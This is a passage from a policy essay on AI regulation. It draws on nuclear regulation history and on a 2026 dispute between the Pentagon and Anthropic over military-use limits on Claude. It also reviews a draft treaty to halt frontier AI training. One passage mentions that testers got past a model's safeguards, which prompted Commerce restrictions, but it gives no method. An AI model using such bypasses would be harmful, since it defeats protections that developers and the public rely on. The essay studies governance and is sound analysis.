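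The unions' argument applies to any AI law that requires permission only at release. If Larkfield has already spent $1 billion on training, refusing to allow the release destroys that investment, whereas a refusal before training would only have postponed the spending.

Congress responded to the Detroit dispute in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish its experts' reports and hold hearings on reactor applications. Congressional staff had considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted it could recruit enough qualified people for purely regulatory work.

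### What Congress separated in 1974

By the 1970s the safety staff had far more reactors to review, and critics increasingly objected that the AEC was regulating an industry it also promoted. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In fiscal 1969 regulation received 3.8% of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 the share had risen to 14%, or $54 million of $386 million. About 1,400 of the commission's 7,439 employees worked on regulation.

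Safety was only one reason for the split. After the energy shortages of 1973, President Nixon also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the two agencies it created opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme, the national laboratories and reactor development, all of which passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over licensing and safety.

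The Senate committee also wanted the NRC to have its own safety researchers. The original bill would have left it to rely on outside contractors or on the agency that was developing reactors. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it had to get its evidence of danger from the developers or from a government laboratory building its own models.

Congress did not give the NRC general authority over the government's own nuclear work. The NRC could license certain demonstration reactors and waste storage facilities, but the development agency would mostly oversee itself, through an assistant administrator for environment and safety. This kind of self-regulation can be expensive, as the weapons plants show. The Energy Department expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cleaning up the Hanford site in Washington state, where the government made plutonium for bombs. Separating the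 regulator from the agency that runs the government's nuclear work makes the regulator more trustworthy, but that agency still needs outside regulation.

### "Not yet" in practice

The NRC can refuse, suspend, or attach conditions to a licence. Some of its orders have done little more than delay a project. In November 1982 it stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of doubts about the quality of the work. The owners could have repaired and finished the plant, but in 1984 they decided, without the NRC's involvement, to turn it into a coal-fired power station.

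Other suspensions have lasted much longer than the original problem seemed to require. When one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the undamaged reactor next to it was already closed for refuelling. The NRC ordered the owner to keep that reactor closed while the agency considered the owner's competence. The reactor did not restart until October 1985, and by then the owner had changed its management, training and equipment.

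The NRC seldom refuses a licence outright. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo, which had not supplied enough information about its small reactor, but left the company free to apply again. An AI regulator could likewise reject a developer's weak safety case and allow it to reapply, provided the regulator said what was missing.

The commission has also paused an entire line of technology. In December 1977 it put decisions on recycling plutonium from used reactor fuel on hold for about two years. A federal appeals court upheld the suspension in 1979. Judge Adams wrote for the court that the commission had acted partly in deference to President Carter, who feared that the plutonium would help other countries build bombs. Even a temporary pause can end a project if investors expect another one. President Reagan lifted the federal ban on commercial recycling in 1981,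 but a large recycling plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, closed without ever opening for business.

The NRC also cannot normally make a company run a plant. In April 1989 it gave a full-power licence to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had cost more than $5 billion. The licence did not oblige the owner to run the plant, and the owner had already agreed to sell it to New York State for one dollar so that the state could dismantle it.

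### The reserve power to take over a plant

In November 1989 the NRC explained that it had only "limited authority" to compel a company to generate electricity (NRC, 1989). It had three such powers. Under section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act, it could order any licensed commercial plant to operate during a war or national emergency declared by Congress. The other two powers apply after the commission has revoked a licence.

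Section 186, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, allows the commission to take back a company's nuclear material as soon as it revokes the licence. In cases it finds to be of "extreme importance" to national defence or public safety, the commission may also enter the plant and operate it before going through the usual procedures. Under section 188, the commission may have a plant seized and run if "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running, for as long as the commission judges necessary or until a new licence takes effect. The needs of the government's own production programme can also justify a seizure under section 188, and the regulations reproduced by FindLaw now leave that decision to the Energy Department.

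The government would have to pay the owner for the use of the plant. In 1989 the NRC reported that it had never used any of these powers and that Congress had provided no money for compensation. So an official who wanted to use them would probably have had to ask Congress for funds first.

There are sensible reasons for such a power. Suppose a city gets most of its electricity from one nuclear plant, and the NRC discovers that the owner has falsified maintenance records. Leaving the owner in charge would be dangerous, but closing the plant might black out the city, so someone else has to run it for a while.

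An AI law could easily end up with the same provision. If hospitals relied on Larkfield's model and the regulator revoked Larkfield's licence, officials would have a good argument for running the model themselves. The argument gets stronger as more people depend on the model, so the most useful systems would be the most likely to come under government control. Congress could instead have a judge appoint an operator for a fixed period, with no right to retrain the model or take on new customers. If the law didn't address this, officials would have to improvise during an emergency.

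### Conditions and retrofits

The NRC has influenced reactors mainly through the conditions it sets. A company proposes a design, but the commission decides what the design must withstand, and under section 187 it can change the terms of existing licences by issuing new rules.

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including those for the main safety systems and their backups, which ran close together. In 1980 the NRC required older plants to separate such cables by distance or fire-resistant barriers, and owners had to rebuild parts of plants that the government had already approved. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered further changes, including better control room instruments and a technical adviser on every shift. In 2009 it told designers of new reactors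 to allow for the crash of a large airliner.

Each of these requirements addressed a real danger, and each gave officials a say in how companies built or ran their plants. If a break-in showed that AI test environments needed a second barrier, a rule requiring one would do the same. It would be perverse to forbid the regulator from making that rule just because it counts as direction.

Two later reforms limit the NRC's discretion. Under a rule from the 1980s, it generally has to show that a change to an existing plant would substantially improve safety and be worth the cost, unless the plant needs the change to meet the basic standard of protection. In 1992, Congress endorsed a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant has to pass, and by law passing them must be "necessary and sufficient" to show that the company built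 the plant as approved. An opponent who wants a hearing before the reactor starts must point to a test the plant has failed or will fail. An AI regulator could similarly publish the tests for a model before training began, which would leave officials much less to bargain over at the end, but it would have to choose those tests before anyone knew what the model could do.

A regulator's familiarity with a technology also influences design. Most of the NRC's detailed rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs needed exemptions or new rules. An AI regulator that understood one kind of model best could similarly delay a new and safer kind.

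### How much regulation slowed nuclear building

In 1974 the AEC expected the number of power reactors in the country to grow from 43 to 1,000 by the end of the century, but there were 104 in 2000. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about three decades.

Supporters of nuclear power often blame the regulator. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that constantly changing rules had made plants unaffordable. He calculated that requirements added during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% and the length of piping by 50%. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work when a rule changed.

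But many cancellations came before Three Mile Island and the rules that followed it. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. They cancelled coal plants too. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in the journal *Joule* that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this increase. However, some of the extra supervision was a response to regulation.

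Interest rates also make them hard to separate. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 5%, a year's delay costs it $100 million in interest. At 12%, the same delay costs $240 million. A regulatory delay of the same length would have done far more damage to a company's finances in 1981, when rates were higher, than in 1965.

More recent projects suggest that getting a licence is only part of the difficulty of building a reactor. In 2012 the NRC approved two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two of the same design in South Carolina. The South Carolina owners abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's second new reactor opened in 2024, about seven years late, and the pair cost more than $30 billion. Regulation probably slowed nuclear building considerably, but the industry also had weak demand and expensive loans. AI companies have waiting customers and eager investors,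 so the same rules might stop far fewer projects.

### Deadlines and a change of mission

Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act lowered the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It also set a 25-month limit on the review of some applications to build an approved design at or beside an existing nuclear site. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this change would weaken the commission's commitment to safety.

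President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025. The order told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within 12. It enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can collect. A company does not get its licence automatically if the commission is late, whereas a drug trial may begin after 30 days. The order also told the commission to rewrite most of its rules. When a lapse in government funding halted normal work at the NRC in October 2025, staff kept working on the tasks in the order.

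The early result has been faster reviews. NRC staff had planned to spend 27 months on the safety review of TerraPower's proposed advanced reactor in Wyoming, but finished in December 2025, after 18 months. The commission granted a construction permit the following March. TerraPower still has to build the reactor and obtain an operating licence, so it is too early to know whether the quicker review missed anything.

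Two other decisions in 2025 weakened the separation Congress made in 1974 between promoting reactors and regulating their safety. On the day he signed the order, Trump told the Energy Department to approve some test reactors outside its own laboratories, which lets a department that promotes reactors judge their safety. In June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Someone designing an AI regulator should expect pressure to approve systems from a president who wants faster development, and possibly pressure to reject them from one who is worried about AI.

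### California's moratorium

States could also delay new nuclear plants. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most dangerous nuclear waste. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, argued that federal law did not allow the ban.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). All nine justices agreed on the result, which surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983). Justice White, writing for seven of them, explained that the Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control over nuclear safety but leaves states to decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. California had argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers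 to pay for an idle plant. The Court accepted this as an economic reason for the moratorium. It added that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power "at all costs".

Under the majority's reasoning, a ban on the same plants would have failed if California had based it on safety. The justices declined to investigate whether the state's economic explanation was its real motive. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state could also refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons.

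The ruling matters for AI because a state could slow development without regulating any model, for example by refusing to approve a data centre because local power lines could not carry the load. If Congress reserved AI safety to a federal agency by law, the state's refusal might still stand, depending on how the law divided authority between the agency and the states. To let one regulator control the pace of development, Congress would have to address electricity and land as well as safety.

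California's moratorium on new nuclear plants also shows how long a conditional pause can last. The state tied it to a step that only the federal government could take, so no utility could meet the condition by building a safer reactor. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel.

### Uranium can be counted

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the NRC as one model for approving frontier AI, with developers making a safety case before they begin. It also treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for keeping dangerous AI research secret, and compares chips to fissile material. That comparison is useful, but it does not apply to finished models.

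A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium. According to the Senate committee's 1974 report, skilled terrorists would need about 44 pounds of plutonium, though one witness thought half that would be enough. The material is hard to make and gives off radiation, and inspectors can weigh it. Even so, accounting has failed at times. In the mid-1960s, a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not explain what had happened to roughly 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium, though its records did show that material was missing.

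If someone copies Larkfield's model weights, Larkfield still has the originals, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The NRC can stop a company from running a reactor by taking back its fuel. An AI regulator that seized Larkfield's weights would gain a copy, but others might still have theirs. Taking custody of a model therefore protects the public less than taking custody of uranium, even though the regulator could misuse the model just as much.

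Chips are closer to uranium because few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material around the world, is a common model for counting chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of AI, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. Mark and Scher therefore want some research classified as well. Keeping research secret has been difficult even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

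Power reactors also stay in use much longer than frontier AI models. The NRC initially licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, so an 18-month review takes up a small fraction of its working life. A review that long would amount to a ban on many frontier models, because they would be outdated by the time it ended.

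## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of private reactors while it built nuclear weapons. People who distrust AI regulators fear that a government that can stop companies from developing AI will likewise want to use it, including for purposes the companies refuse. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic lift its last two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings under different statutes.

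### Two limits and a deadline

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a good relationship at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal warfare by fully autonomous weapons.

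In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and on weapons that operate without human control. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an analyst may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everybody's and compile a file on each adult in the country, which a promise to obey the law would not rule out.

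The department held that an elected government decides, within the law, how to use its armed forces, and that no supplier should have a veto. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who decides, and neither side pointed to a planned operation.

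Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. Once the department had installed a working copy of a Claude model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see what officials asked it, change it or shut it down. The usage policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic might never have found out if officials had broken it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused that Thursday.

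On Friday President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The following week Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

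### Refusing to buy, and stopping others from buying

The government, like any customer, may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin's injunction (2026) expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to another company, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

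Choosing its suppliers doesn't let the government direct or take over a company that refuses. It can still influence the industry, because companies will design models to suit a large buyer that demands the same clause from all of them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than ending a contract. Read literally, it would have stopped a firm that makes boots for the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. A threat on that scale, made to change two terms of use, amounts to a power to direct the company.

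Anthropic refused to delete the two clauses. Under the simple bargaining formula used earlier, it should have given in, since deleting them would have hurt it far less than losing billions of dollars. But the formula leaves out the company's purpose, and its leaders considered the limits part of that purpose. Anthropic also sued on 9 March, and Lin blocked the measures only 17 days later, before most of the losses had occurred. In June, when its models were off the market and it had not gone to court, the company negotiated.

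### The same facts in two courts

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. One of the two letters relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, secretly add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this describes covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

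Lin also found that the department had not followed its own procedure. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, a claim the government later stopped defending. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

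The other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

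The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the department's continued negotiations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as evidence that nobody believed Anthropic was a saboteur. The appeals court reasoned that if officials had wanted to punish Amodei for his opinions, they would not have pursued a contract after he published them. Both inferences are reasonable, but Lin's better fits the posts that imposed the ban, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology.

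The appeals court read the 2018 law very broadly. As National Law Review points out, its reading could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who does not pay. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could exclude any of them for a refusal it disliked. Another department might at the same time demand more refusals, as Commerce in effect did when it approved a stricter filter for Fable 5. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deceptive or subversive conduct.

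For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

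### Forcing a company to supply its model

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Commerce Department regulations under the Act let a company reject a priority defence order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, and that a version of Claude that would control weapons by itself was a product it had never made.

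An order to hand over the existing model without the contract terms would mostly have expanded the department's custody of it. An order to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing would have been a clear case of direction, because officials would have been telling engineers what to build. It would also have raised a free-speech problem. The civil liberties group FIRE (2026) argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Courts have not settled this question, but a judge would probably be more troubled by an order to change what a model says than by an order to deliver a copy.

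Seizing the company's weights would need even clearer authority. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over a factory that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind, and the government would have to persuade a court that the law also covers a trained model.

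Lin observed that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because compelling Anthropic would have implied that the company was essential to national security, while excluding it would have implied that it was dangerous. The threats still made sense together as a bargaining tactic, since Anthropic could not refuse safely.

### Whether the June order was another punishment

About three and a half months after the break with the Pentagon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of targeting the company again, because it had singled out Anthropic's models and published no reasons.

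There are good reasons to be suspicious of the letter. The administration had just tried to cripple Anthropic, and Commerce offices had removed its products in March on the president's orders. Anthropic also reported that rival models could find the vulnerabilities that had alarmed officials, but no rival received a similar letter.

Even so, Commerce's stated reasons were more substantial than the Pentagon's. Amazon and British testers had both got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Commerce lifted the order once Anthropic had installed a new filter. Relations between Anthropic and the government had also improved by then. In April Amodei had held what Lin's ruling calls "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about an earlier Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government, accepted limits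 on GPT-5.6 later in June. On the public evidence, concern about hacking is a better explanation than revenge for Commerce's decision to act, but it explains less well why the order covered every foreigner in the world.

Lin could assess the Pentagon's motives because the lawsuit forced the government to produce its memorandum and emails from the negotiations, and Anthropic added an email in which Michael called a deal "very close". Nobody obtained the equivalent papers from Commerce, because Legion LegalTech dropped its case. A rule requiring a regulator to publish its evidence within days, with dangerous details removed, would have exposed any grudge and helped officials who had acted honestly show that they had.

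### Governments that exempt themselves

Some opponents of AI regulation think the problem extends beyond one administration. Politicians answer to voters in their own country at the next election, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born. Governments also compete with one another militarily. These opponents therefore expect governments to restrict companies while continuing to develop autonomous weapons, propaganda and surveillance for themselves. Their usual example is nuclear technology, where governments built enormous arsenals while their rules held back civilian power. A regulator might slow AI overall but still leave its most dangerous uses further ahead of other uses.

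Existing laws and proposals give this argument some support. The EU AI Act exempts purely military systems, and the AI Futures Project's proposed limits on computing would apply only to companies. A slowdown with such an exemption could even help the armed forces, because it would become cheaper for them to hire engineers and obtain chips that companies could no longer use for frontier training.

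The Pentagon dispute supports only half of the argument. Officials did want to be free of limits on surveillance and weapons. But no federal law was slowing Anthropic or its competitors in February, and the absence of such a law did not reduce the government's interest in their models. The nuclear example has the same weakness, since the United States built and used atomic bombs before it had a civilian nuclear industry to regulate. The First Amendment and procurement rules, which bind the government, impeded officials in this case. Opponents of military AI have a reason to want more laws of that kind, whether or not private developers are regulated.

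Leaving the decision to companies is also a problem, because they are not accountable to the public either. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, a few unelected executives could have been deciding military questions during an operation.

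Anthropic can also change its policy at any time, and it had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A company's refusal does not bind its competitors, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If mass surveillance by AI is dangerous, the public needs a rule that applies whichever company gets the contract.

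### Limits on the government's own AI

The broadest option is a slowdown that also covers state projects. If Congress limited the chips Larkfield may use to build better models but exempted military work, Larkfield could sign a defence contract and train much the same model on the same chips. A rule without the exemption would prevent this, and would also stop a national AI project from continuing while companies waited.

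Such a rule would have to be enforceable against the government. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past hazardous-waste violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly agreed to let states impose such fines on federal agencies. Congress changed the law within six months to allow them. An AI statute would need a similar provision, along with inspectors cleared to enter secret data centres.

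Even a well-enforced slowdown would not have prevented any of the abuses at issue in February. The Pentagon wanted to use a finished model, and a limit on training does not stop the use of existing models for surveillance. A slowdown also would not have stopped Hegseth from blacklisting Anthropic.

A second safeguard is to separate the regulator from military and intelligence users, as Congress separated reactor safety from reactor development in 1974. If the Pentagon had also licensed frontier models, Hegseth could have threatened to halt Anthropic's next training run as well as its government business. Separation could also keep intelligence agencies from using the regulator's records of model weaknesses to attack other people's systems, provided the law restricted what the regulator could share.

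A separate regulator would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion, because the Pentagon acted as a buyer. Separation also does not guarantee that an agency will resist the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude on 28 February, the day after Trump's post, and Lin counted it among the agencies that had acted unlawfully. Commerce was already separate from the Pentagon in June, but that did little to dispel the suspicion that it was retaliating against Anthropic over the same dispute.

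Two narrower changes would have helped Anthropic more. Congress could bar an official who negotiates a contract from assessing the risk posed by the other party. The Pentagon's regulations already gave that job to someone else, but a statute would be harder to ignore. Congress could also limit the 2018 law to adversaries, as the older law is. That would remove the basis for the exclusion still in force, while leaving the department free to buy from other suppliers.

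The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, which none of these measures would settle. It proposes that Congress list especially risky areas, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and ban the use of AI in them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the model, its safeguards, test results, operators and intended use. Congress could then approve that system, with conditions, by passing an ordinary law. The ban would not cover testing, development or narrow AI tools.

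The institute compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Today, a president who wants to abuse power needs many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and some will refuse. An obedient AI system could do the work of a whole department, so its design may matter as much as who runs the department.

Under this rule, "all lawful uses" would have excluded mass surveillance by AI unless Congress had approved it, so Anthropic could have accepted the clause on that point. The rule would also have applied to OpenAI and every other supplier, because companies that wilfully helped with a banned use would face penalties. It would not have stopped Hegseth from blacklisting Anthropic. Nor would it have resolved the dispute over autonomous weapons abroad, since the institute's suggested list covers mainly domestic uses, though Congress could add such weapons.

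Enforcement would be difficult. The supplier may be unable to see how officials use its model, and prosecutors would work for the same president as those officials. The institute models its penalties partly on the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money Congress has not provided. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under that act. The president would also have strong reasons to veto the proposal.

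The institute admits that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise, and suggests giving Congress its own AI research office. Gridlock would at least favour caution, because a system would stay banned if Congress did nothing. But the government could meanwhile build and test a complete surveillance system, which would be ready to use as soon as a frightened Congress approved it after an attack. Congress could reduce that danger by giving approvals an expiry date, which the institute suggests for the riskiest systems.

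## A treaty body that could halt AI worldwide

Congress can restrict American companies and agencies but cannot stop a laboratory in Shanghai, so a worldwide halt would need a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would stop the training of more capable general-purpose models until people know how to make them safe, which might take decades. The body in charge would build no AI itself, but its powers over chips, research and medium-sized models would go well beyond delay, and member states could bomb a data centre to enforce the ban.

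The team offers the text as an illustration. A closely related version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters said there that they were not well versed in international law and expected several treaties to cover its contents.

### What would stop and what could continue

The draft has two main limits on training. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and only runs of more than 10^22 would need approval first. If each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, a run on all of them would pass the lower limit in under two minutes and the upper one in under three hours.

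The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. Larkfield could keep running its old models for customers but could not change them much, because the draft limits further training of a model that predates the agreement to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

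Companies could keep their chips, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster just under the limit would be of little use for training a forbidden model. Inspectors would monitor registered chips continuously, and owners would have to switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory to a registered facility.

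Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves. Better training methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s now would need fewer than two after two years and about a fifth of one after four. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a fifth of one is roughly a good home computer.

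The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of training a model across scattered sites. Officials would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Member states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing anything prohibited, though work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions more know the basics, so the number of people monitored would depend heavily on how officials defined the prohibited topics.

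### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first it would consist of the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council could dismiss. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a computing cluster must be registered, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

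Other countries could join, but they would have no vote at the start. The two council members could amend any article on their own, and the amendment would bind a member such as Brazil even if it objected. The Netherlands would also have no vote, although the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip factories need. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the drafters hope it would promise to follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the main nuclear treaty.

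Sorted by the kind of power they give, the main provisions look like this:

| Power in the draft | Kind of power |
|---|---|
| Ban training above 10^24 operations | Delay |
| Pause a smaller run that shows worrying abilities | Delay |
| Prohibit research and its publication | Delay, with no date for resuming |
| Approve each run between the two limits, require changes, and allow only listed methods | Directing power |
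| Permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars | Directing power |
| Obtain copies of models trained under supervision | Custody of fairly weak models |
| Confiscate chips or disable them remotely | Control of hardware |

Case-by-case approval would bring back the bargaining problem, because an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each run between the limits, in writing and on site. The Chinese inspector could hold up a model that Larkfield was training for hospitals until the company changed it, and the American inspector could do the same to a model being trained in Shanghai. Fear of retaliation might restrain them both. They might also trade approvals while companies in other countries waited.

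The draft treaty is unclear about who could get copies of models. The technical body could request any model trained under supervision, including the finished version. Under one article, governments would not gain access to models they did not train, but another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Either government could argue that this includes the weights of a suspicious model. A leak would do limited harm because these models would be weaker than ones already on sale, but a final treaty should specify whether governments can have the weights.

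### What a treaty can authorise

The International Court of Justice has varied in how readily it infers unwritten powers from a treaty body's duties. After extremists murdered a United Nations mediator in Jerusalem in 1948, the court decided that the UN could claim compensation, although its Charter did not mention such claims. In 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because governments had made that body responsible for health, not the law of war. A treaty meant to create a narrow regulator should therefore list what the regulator may never do, such as train a model or choose who may use one.

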